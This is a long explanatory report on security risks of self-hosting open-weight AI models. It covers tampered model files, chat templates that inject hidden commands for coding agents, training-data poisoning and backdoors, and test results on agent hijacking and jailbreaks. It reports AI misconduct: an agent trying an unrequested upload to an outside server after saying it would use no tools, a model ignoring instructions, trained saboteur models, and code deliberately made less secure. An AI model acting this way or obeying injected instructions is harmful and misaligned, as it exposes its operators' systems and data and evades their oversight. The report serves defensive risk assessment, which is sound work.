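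In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for tampered GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims may be lower than the number of downloads, because one person can download a file more than once.

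Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program hidden after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF files never reads. The program would give an attacker remote control of the computer, but at first nothing started it. The attacker uploaded the models on November 22 and 24, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. On November 26, the attacker changed the chat templates so that each model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command unpacked and started the hidden program.

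The other three models targeted coding agents. If a user's message contained a certain phrase, the chat template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The user would not have seen the instruction in the chat window. This method could also be used outside GGUF, because models in safetensors format have chat templates too, usually in a separate file.

Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the scan found about one malicious repository in every 45,000. That is reassuring, although a scan can only detect the tricks it was designed to detect. Hugging Face has disabled all five models, but when Faisal wrote, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

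The maker of a copy may also alter the model and say so. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models whose labels showed that someone had removed their safeguards. An employee who picks one by mistake gets a model that behaves quite differently from the one the company tested.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than attacks. A volunteer may compress a model too heavily or include an outdated chat template. Neither mistake causes an error message, but the model gives worse answers. An organisation can avoid most of these problems by using the developer's own compressed version or compressing the original itself. If it has to use someone else's copy, it should at least compare the chat template, which is usually short enough to read, with the developer's.

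### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight out of a trillion would alter a model's hash just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A user can therefore check a download by comparing its hash with the one the developer published.

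Comparing hashes only helps if the published hash is correct. If the file and the hash are on the same website, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent got in through the system that processes datasets and reached internal credentials. It is safer to get the hash from a different site than the file, such as the developer's own website. Many Chinese developers publish on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, so an adopter can also compare the hashes on the two sites.

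A digital signature addresses this weakness by linking the hash to a secret that only the developer has. Here is an example with very small numbers:

1. The developer chooses a secret key, 7, and publishes a matching public key, 3, along with the number 33.
2. Suppose the hash of the model is 4. The developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
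3. A user calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the download, so the signature is valid.

If someone altered the file and its hash became 5, the user would still get 4 from the signature and see that the numbers didn't match. To make a valid signature for the altered file, the attacker would need the secret key. Anyone could work out the secret key, 7, from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes finding the secret one impractical. A thief who steals only the developer's Hugging Face password can upload new files but can't sign them.

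Both methods prove that a file is unchanged, but not that it was harmless to begin with. A user who recorded the hash of a Mir2k model on the first day would have noticed when the attacker changed its chat template. But the Windows program was in the file from the start, so the original hash covered it too.

Adopters also can't use a hash to confirm that a compressed copy came from the original, because compression changes nearly every byte. Few developers seem to sign their weights, so most adopters have to rely on hashes.

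### How unsafe models spread

Many developers don't make even these basic checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar searched public code on the software-sharing site GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 per cent, across 5,040 projects.

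People had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivative models, which together had nearly 23,000 downloads. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 24 derivatives, and only four of them had switched to safetensors. A company that checks where a fine-tuned model was uploaded, but not which model it was built from, could miss this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for patterns in how 817 of the projects used the models. None of the patterns included checking a hash or a model's origin. In a closer look at three popular libraries, they found 533 places where code loaded, without protection, a model flagged for unsafe files. The loading function had no suitable safeguard in 272 of these places. In the other 261, it had one, but the programmer had not used it or had turned it off.

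These figures overstate the danger somewhat. A model's name in a project doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the flagged model with the most mentions was a test file that Hugging Face made for its own use. The flags also come from automatic scans, which are sometimes wrong. The study's main examples are small, older models, so it doesn't show how carefully a company would handle a model as large as LongCat-2.0. But a programmer who is used to loading small models without checks may well load a large one the same way.

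### Flaws in the serving software

Programs that run a model for its users, such as vLLM, are complicated and change quickly. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces 929 bugs from five widely used programs to 28 root causes. The count includes bugs of all kinds, not only those that help attackers.

vLLM had a serious security flaw in 2025. A large model often runs on several machines that pass data to each other. When used with an optional component called Mooncake, vLLM sent some of this data as pickle files, over a connection open to anyone who could reach the machine. An attacker could send a malicious file and take over the server without changing the model. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. Later that year, the security company Oligo reported similar code in serving software from Meta, Nvidia and others. Programmers had copied some of it from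 one project to another.

An attacker can also tamper with the software before anyone installs it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular package for image-recognition models. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's release process to publish versions that mined cryptocurrency. These versions came through the official channel, so checking them against the official hashes would not have revealed the tampering.

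Users of the package noticed the problem and reported it on GitHub. Formal vulnerability databases can lag by up to 392 days, so whoever maintains a model server should also follow the software project's own announcements.

### Isolation and an inventory

No check catches everything, so a careful organisation also limits the damage a bad file could do. It can first open a new model in a sandbox, an environment with no passwords, company data or internet connection. If the model is in pickle format, the organisation can convert it to safetensors there and move only the converted file to its main servers.

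The model server rarely needs to contact the internet. A firewall can let the company's own applications send requests to the server but block every connection the server starts. Malicious code could then steal a password but would have nowhere to send it. The firewall shouldn't make an exception for Hugging Face once the model has been downloaded, because the fake Llama model sent its stolen data through Hugging Face.

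Blocking outbound traffic also settles the common worry that Chinese models send data to their developers. Weights can't transmit data by themselves, and a server can't send data out if it can't open a connection.

However, isolation would not have stopped the Mir2k attack if an employee had copied the command from the chat window and run it on a laptop. An AI agent that needs to browse the web or send email also cannot be fully isolated, but the organisation can restrict it to a short list of websites and give it only the permissions its task requires.

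An inventory, or bill of materials, lets a company find out in minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects it. An entry for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would give the exact version, the hash of each file, any custom code, the compression, the version of the serving software, and the applications that use the model. An entry for a derivative would also name the model it came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists such inventories among the main defences at this stage, along with signatures and isolated loading.

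For ordinary software, tools automatically compare a project's components with lists of known flaws and warn the programmer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature, so people still do much of this work by hand.

### When someone else runs the model

Customers who use a hosted model can't do most of these checks, because the host has the files. The host could compress the model more heavily to save money, change the chat template, or fall behind on security updates. A contract can specify the version and the compression and forbid the host from keeping prompts. Some cloud machines can also produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, which is stronger evidence than the host's promise.

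The customer can also regularly run the same set of questions and compare the scores with those of a trusted copy. This catches large changes but not small ones. Suppose the trusted copy gets 80 per cent of 500 questions right. The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about five points, so a drop from 80 to 77 per cent could easily be due to chance. A test with 5,000 questions would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points.

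### Which of these risks depend on the country

The attacks on files and software have little to do with a model's country of origin. Criminals have used the names of both Chinese and American models for their fakes, and a flaw in vLLM is equally dangerous whichever model it runs. The choice of website matters more than the developer's nationality. Neither ModelScope, which is Chinese, nor PyTorch Hub, which is American, had documented scanning.

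The host's country does matter, because its government may be able to demand customers' data. A Chinese host raises this concern even if it runs an American model.

The developer's country could also matter if its government ordered the developer to tamper with an official release. The hashes and signatures would still be valid, because the developer would have made them. Isolation would still limit what any harmful code in the files could do, but it would be much less useful against a backdoor trained into the weights, which none of the file checks can detect.

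## Hidden behaviour in the weights and how far tests can find it

A backdoor trained into a model's weights stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, and checks on the model's files can't detect it. Researchers have planted such backdoors in small models with surprisingly little data. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a government planting a backdoor in a major open-weight model, but testers could easily miss one.

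### How a backdoor gets into a model

A backdoor is a learned association, like everything else in the weights. If enough training examples pair an unusual phrase with insecure code, the model becomes more likely to write insecure code after that phrase, and its other behaviour may change little.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible attackers by how much of the development process they control. An outsider can post poisoned text on websites that developers collect for training, without knowing whether anyone will use it. An employee can add examples directly, but has to get them past code reviews and data audits. A dishonest developer controls everything and only has to produce a model that passes other people's tests. Anyone else can download the finished weights, train them further and publish the result.

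Poisoned web pages can end up in an American model as easily as in a Chinese one. Developers also often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate those contractors to poison the data. Xiaomi bought some of MiMo's training material from vendors.

Derivative models are a particular problem because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so comparing hashes doesn't help. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Anyone who uploaded one of these models could also have added a backdoor. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that stores the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original weights. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA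 Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRAs before anyone uses them.

### How little data it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents in small and large models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with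 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data would have taken 260 million tokens.

The same researchers got a similar result when they fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How often the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

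It isn't clear how far this applies to a leading model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has nearly 80 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and gibberish is probably easier to teach than subtle sabotage. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened. This is an obstacle for an outsider who poisons web pages, because the developer will train the model much more before release, but a dishonest developer can avoid it by planting the backdoor last.

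### Why screening the data may not be enough

Developers screen training data for harmful material, but examples that pass can still do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers told a Claude model to write data that would pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

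The researchers deliberately favoured the attackers by letting them practise against the developer's own monitor, which few real attackers can do. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. But a dishonest developer does not have to pass any screening.

Clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that a copy without the German instruction had written for other users. The model trained on the mixture responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and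 to none of the others.

A possible explanation is that training divides the credit for the German habit between two features of every poisoned example, the number-list task and the name Michael. For example, if the task gets 0.95 and the name gets 0.05, a request for a short story that mentions Michael contains only the name, so the habit has a strength of 0.05 and the model answers in English. The clean lists involve the same task without the habit, so training on them pushes the task's share to zero and the name's share up to 1.

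The number lists work only if both models start from the same weights, but the wider effect doesn't depend on that. Another experiment used outdated bird names as the poisoned examples, which can make a model write like a 19th-century author. Adding modern bird names raised the share of 19th-century-style answers to Michael from 8.1 to 71.9 per cent. Clarke and colleagues also used examples of a model gaming its tests, paired with an instruction to do so. Qwen3-8B trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when it saw the instruction again. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when four-fifths of the training examples were clean.

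Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakens a backdoor. Their result may differ from Clarke and colleagues' because they added general clean text after the poisoning, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed in clean data from the start and matched it closely to the poisoned examples. Clean data on unrelated tasks didn't create a backdoor. The effect also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the language models tested were small.

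An adopter could run into this when fine-tuning. Suppose a company buys a set of example conversations, trains a trial model on them and finds nothing wrong. It then adds its own conversations in the same format. If the purchased set was poisoned, the company's clean data could supply the missing contrast, so the company should test the model trained on the final mixture.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

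The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour in a real Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code, sometimes adding a few irrelevant words to the instructions. Without the extra words, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. This is an increase of 43 per cent, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent.

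CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. It paired each task with 121 versions of the instructions and ran each pair five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. It ran the raw weights of DeepSeek's full model, so filters on the company's online service can't explain the difference.

CrowdStrike collected only 250 answers for each version of the instructions. With samples that small, chance alone would produce a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent, as seen with Tibet, in roughly one of every 70 comparisons, and CrowdStrike could make 120 of them. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because the words that led to significantly less secure code included Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese Communist Party. A smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 behaved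 in much the same way, often more strongly.

Another AI model graded the answers. Measured against a person's grades for 85 of them, it was 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between two groups of answers rather than create one. But the grader might have wrongly flagged code more often when it mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet, and 85 answers are too few to rule that out.

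In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community. It looked complete, with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but anyone could open the administrators' page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these cases, it set out a full plan for the code in its written reasoning and then refused in one line. DeepSeek's training evidently shaped how the model responds to the name.

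CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek planned the insecure code. It may instead be a side effect of training R1 to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, which may then have affected its programming. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. In a well-known example, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on that example and reports the same effect under many other training conditions. In R1, the effect would have spread in the opposite direction, from political training to code.

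A bank in Tibet gets worse code whether or not anyone intended it, but the cause affects what to expect from other models. If the flaw is an accident of political training, models from Xiaomi and Meituan could have it too, since the same law covers them. Models from other countries could have different trigger words that nobody has thought to try.

R1 came out in January 2025, and its successors may behave differently. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* still cited the original result in August 2026, which suggests that no well-known study had repeated the test on a newer model.

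### What a clean test result means

Suppose a tester runs n random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits the result reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A model that fails on average once in 2,000 prompts would still pass this test quite often.

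The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible, at 95 per cent confidence | Chance of catching a one-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.3 per cent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 per cent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26 per cent |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95 per cent |

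The formula assumes the trials are independent and the test prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use. Running 50 prompts 60 times each gives 3,000 trials but reveals much less than running 3,000 different prompts once each.

Deliberate triggers break the second assumption. If a trigger is four words in a fixed order from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester trying a million of them every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it on a web page or in a document that the model will read. The attack could then work every time, even if the failure rate on ordinary prompts is one in a trillion.

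Testers do much better when they can guess the trigger. CrowdStrike found its effect because the politically sensitive subjects were easy to list. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in R1, a company checking a newer model would need about 400 answers with the sensitive words and 400 without. That is affordable for one suspected trigger, but the company has to have guessed the right one.

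### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere observed a very rare behaviour in Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it described in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), right after stating in its written reasoning that it would use no tools, the model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

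The story alarmed people because self-hosting is supposed to keep data in-house. Alibaba had released the model on August 24, and KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads.

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that outside researchers favoured the second explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that his company's own models had also developed odd behaviours in training. Critics objected that, during its investigation, Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour by supplying the start of a network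 command, instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. Cohere also competes with Alibaba, as Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes.

The security company Check Point replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This is evidence against a backdoor, because someone who wanted to steal data would presumably have it sent to a server they controlled. A bad habit from training is a better explanation, though the replays can't show what Alibaba intended.

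Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000. A second run of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule. A buyer who ran 3,000 trials would have had at most a 3 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. But a company whose agents make ten million calls a month could see up to 100 attempts a month if its own rate were as high as Cohere's upper limit. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections would stop these attempts, whatever their cause.

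### Looking inside the model

Open weights also let investigators examine the model's internal calculations. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula for detecting a pattern in these numbers. Researchers can build one by recording the activations when the model answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and subtracting one set from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe flags a new prompt if its activations lie far along that direction.

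In 2024 Anthropic's researchers tested a probe on models in which they had planted backdoors. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. But a probe only reacts when the trigger is in the prompt, so it can work as an alarm while the model is running but can't show in advance that the model has no backdoor. False alarms are also a problem. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the operator gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

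Harabor and colleagues tried to go further and switch backdoors off. They took 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights and pushed their activations along a direction built from the questions in Anthropic's study. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. The results suggest that the direction a probe finds isn't what controls the backdoor. Probes may still be useful for detecting backdoors, since detecting a backdoor doesn't require disabling it.

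Other detectors look for unusual statistics in the weights, or use the weights to search for inputs that cause strange outputs. Zingg and colleagues report that both these detectors and those that examine only a model's answers can be effective. But both kinds often fail when poisoning has changed a model's behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on a specific trigger.

A derivative is probably easier to examine than an original release, because an investigator can subtract the original's weights and see exactly what changed. But fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, and a list of those changes doesn't show how they affect the model's behaviour.

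Investigators can also combine several methods in an audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise with three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, which would still produce that result about 5 per cent of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they were doing, which a real attacker would surely try to provide.

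Zingg and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights, though this doesn't mean anyone has done so in a trillion-weight language model. They also cite a more hopeful theoretical result, that a program wrapped around a model can remove some kinds of poisoning without having to detect it.

A backdoor may not be repairable even after it is found. Further training sometimes only teaches the model to hide the flaw better, and the only sure remedy is to retrain it from scratch. Most adopters can't do that, so they would have to switch models.

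### Would open training data help?

Users have little ability to verify a model without its training data, as Cable and Black argued. But Zingg and colleagues conclude that even users of fully open models, such as Ai2's OLMo, which are released with their training data, still have to trust the developer.

Poisoned documents are hard to find in training data, partly because there is so much of it. A person reading 30 trillion tokens, the quantity in MiMo's first stage of training, would need about 170,000 years without sleep. Software is faster but makes mistakes. If the data consisted of 30 billion documents and a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to sort through 30 million false alarms to find 250 poisoned documents. An attacker can also disguise the documents. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change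 after training.

Users also can't confirm that the published data produced the published weights. With ordinary software, anyone can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the published file. But training a model twice on the same data gives different weights, because small variations in timing and rounding add up. Retraining would also be expensive. A dishonest developer could therefore leave poisoned examples out of the published data.

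Several techniques could eventually close this gap. In attested training, a part of the chip that even its owner can't tamper with runs the training program and signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. The user then has to trust the chipmaker instead of the developer. So far researchers have shown this to work only for fine-tuning and for small models. Another approach lets an outsider check the training calculations directly, but it has worked only for models of about a billion weights, and the outsider needs a lot of computing power.

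Even an open dataset can contain material from closed models. Language models generated much of the mathematics and coding data that Nvidia used in the later training of Nemotron. Clarke and colleagues' number lists suggest that such text can pass traits between models without a reader noticing, at least when the models started from the same weights.

Open data is most useful once someone suspects a particular trigger and can search the dataset for it. It also lets users check whether a developer trained on benchmark questions, and open training code lets them check whether someone tampered with the order of the examples. These are good reasons to prefer an open model over a similar one with closed data, but these checks provide much less assurance than open-source software does.

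### Has a government planted one?

No public source appears to document a state planting a backdoor in a major open-weight release. The R1 result and the Qwen upload come closest, but both have plausible innocent explanations.

People who want tighter controls on Chinese models have a strong reason to cite a proven case of a government training hidden behaviour into a model, but they don't cite one. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, stresses that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and says that poisoning is "not a theoretical problem". His evidence for this is a count of 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face, but the count covers unsafe files from all kinds of uploaders, not hidden behaviour of this kind. Just Security's article relies on CrowdStrike's result and on weak safeguards.

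This silence is only modest evidence that no such backdoor exists, because tests can easily miss one. Just Security lists whether a model has a backdoor among the things testers can measure. Testers can sometimes prove that a backdoor exists, but they can't rule one out, and Fedasiuk accepts that no certification could guarantee that a model has none.

Even after researchers confirm a backdoor, they might not be able to tell who was responsible. A developer could claim it collected poisoned web pages unknowingly, and Zingg and colleagues point out that this would be hard to disprove. This deniability makes planting a backdoor more attractive to a government. But published weights are permanent evidence that researchers everywhere can study with better tools in later years, and Chinese developers could lose many of their foreign customers if a backdoor were discovered.

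A backdoor would also have to be useful to whoever planted it. An attacker would have trouble delivering the trigger to a model that sorts a company's old invoices on an isolated server, and might gain nothing by it. A coding agent that reads public web pages and can change a power company's software is a far better target, because the attacker can put the trigger on a web page and the agent can then make harmful changes to the software.

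## What government testers found about security and political bias

Testers can measure how a model responds to known attacks and to questions they choose in advance, but nobody can rule out a hidden trigger. CAISI has published the most detailed results, which show that security varies a lot among Chinese developers' models. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than agents built on American models. In July 2026, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Tests of political bias have found Chinese models repeating official Chinese positions, though how often depends on the model, the language and the subject.

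### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI downloads a Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers, rather than using the developer's online service or a third-party host. It warns that those services could give different results, especially on security. Its results therefore describe what an organisation gets if it hosts the model itself without adding anything to it.

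CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives the fullest account of the method. In the hijacking test, the model works as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide hostile instructions in one of these three places. They use four malicious tasks, which makes 12 combinations of task and hiding place. The main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of scenarios in which the agent follows the hidden instructions.

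The testers start with 31 attack texts from public sources. For each model and each combination, they find the text that works best on one set of scenarios, then measure its success rate on another set. A real attacker who knew which model a company used could choose an attack the same way.

The second set of scenarios keeps luck from inflating the result. If all 31 texts really worked 5 per cent of the time and the testers tried each one on 20 scenarios, there would be about a 91 per cent chance that at least one text would succeed three or more times. Reporting that text's score would put the success rate at 15 per cent or higher, but on new scenarios it would probably fall to around 5 per cent.

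CAISI also has a program that writes new attacks for a particular model, tries them, and searches for stronger ones. The results show how many attempts an attacker might need. CAISI repeats the search five times, but only for one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

Another test measures how often a model refuses 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting past a victim's defences. The testers send the requests as they are, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. Other AI models judge whether each answer fully complies.

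A model can agree to help and still give a useless answer, so CAISI also measures detail. It lists keywords that a useful answer to each question would contain and scores the answer by the percentage that appear. CAISI tests sensitive biology questions in a similar way, but it doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

Finally, the testers give the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, each of which requires building a working attack that exploits a known browser flaw. They count how many messages the model completes before it refuses to continue, up to a limit of 300.

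### DeepSeek in September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's first large evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulated tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

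The summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates, which greatly affect a user's risk. If 1 per cent of attacks succeeded against the American agents, about 12 per cent would succeed against DeepSeek's. A company that received 20 such attacks would then have an 18 per cent chance of at least one hijacking with an American agent and a 92 per cent chance with DeepSeek's. If the American rate were only 0.1 per cent, the chances would be about 2 and 21 per cent.

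When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI had tested only three models from one company, but some people applied the results to Chinese models in general. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction, that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC [People's Republic of China] models are easier to subvert". CAISI's next full set of security tests gave different results.

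### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked it. CAISI's program for writing new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models it tested, but fewer than against the American closed models.

The two results together suggest some caution, because Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to ignore well-known attack texts, which anyone can collect, and such training might protect it less well against new ones. An adopter can reasonably expect GLM-5.2 to resist an attacker who copies a text from the internet, but a patient attacker with a copy of the weights could practise until an attack worked.

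GLM-5.2 refused most of the overtly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best public jailbreak. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks.

The difference probably comes from how the requests were worded. The 30 requests included a criminal purpose, while an ExploitBench task is just a flawed program and an instruction to attack it. Security researchers do this work legitimately and would have little use for a model that refused all of it, but a criminal can also leave out the purpose. In training, GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise malicious language more than dangerous work.

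GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't grade accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would score as well as a correct one, and the results don't show that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

Z.ai published no results of its own for hijacking or refusals, so CAISI's figures have no counterpart from the developer.

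### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 later that month found the same weakness. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated network. They published no hijacking results, and ran only a small selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted at the time.

CAISI's most recent report on a Chinese model, published on September 17, assesses the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. The most specific figures on the model's safeguards come from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to models with this level of hacking ability, so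 independent replication would be valuable.

Anthropic and CAISI tested different models with different techniques, which may be why this result seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 held up moderately well against public jailbreaks. Anthropic simulated attacks, whereas CAISI sent single requests with an obviously malicious purpose, which GLM-5.2 was good at detecting.

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it protects GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and with training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, a download normally includes only the training, so customers of Z.ai's own service may get a better-protected model than the one Anthropic described.

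In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An agent that ignores limits on its actions can cause damage even without an attacker.

### Who is at risk

Hijacking and ignored instructions mainly threaten the organisation that runs the agent and anyone whose data the agent can reach. The test results on these two problems are the ones to look at first when choosing a model for work that involves email, customer records or company software.

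A model that doesn't refuse harmful requests mainly threatens people other than its adopter. Attackers can download GLM-5.2's weights whether or not a bank uses the model, so a bank that rejects it because it will build exploits doesn't make anyone safer from those exploits. The bank's choice does affect its own exposure to hijacking.

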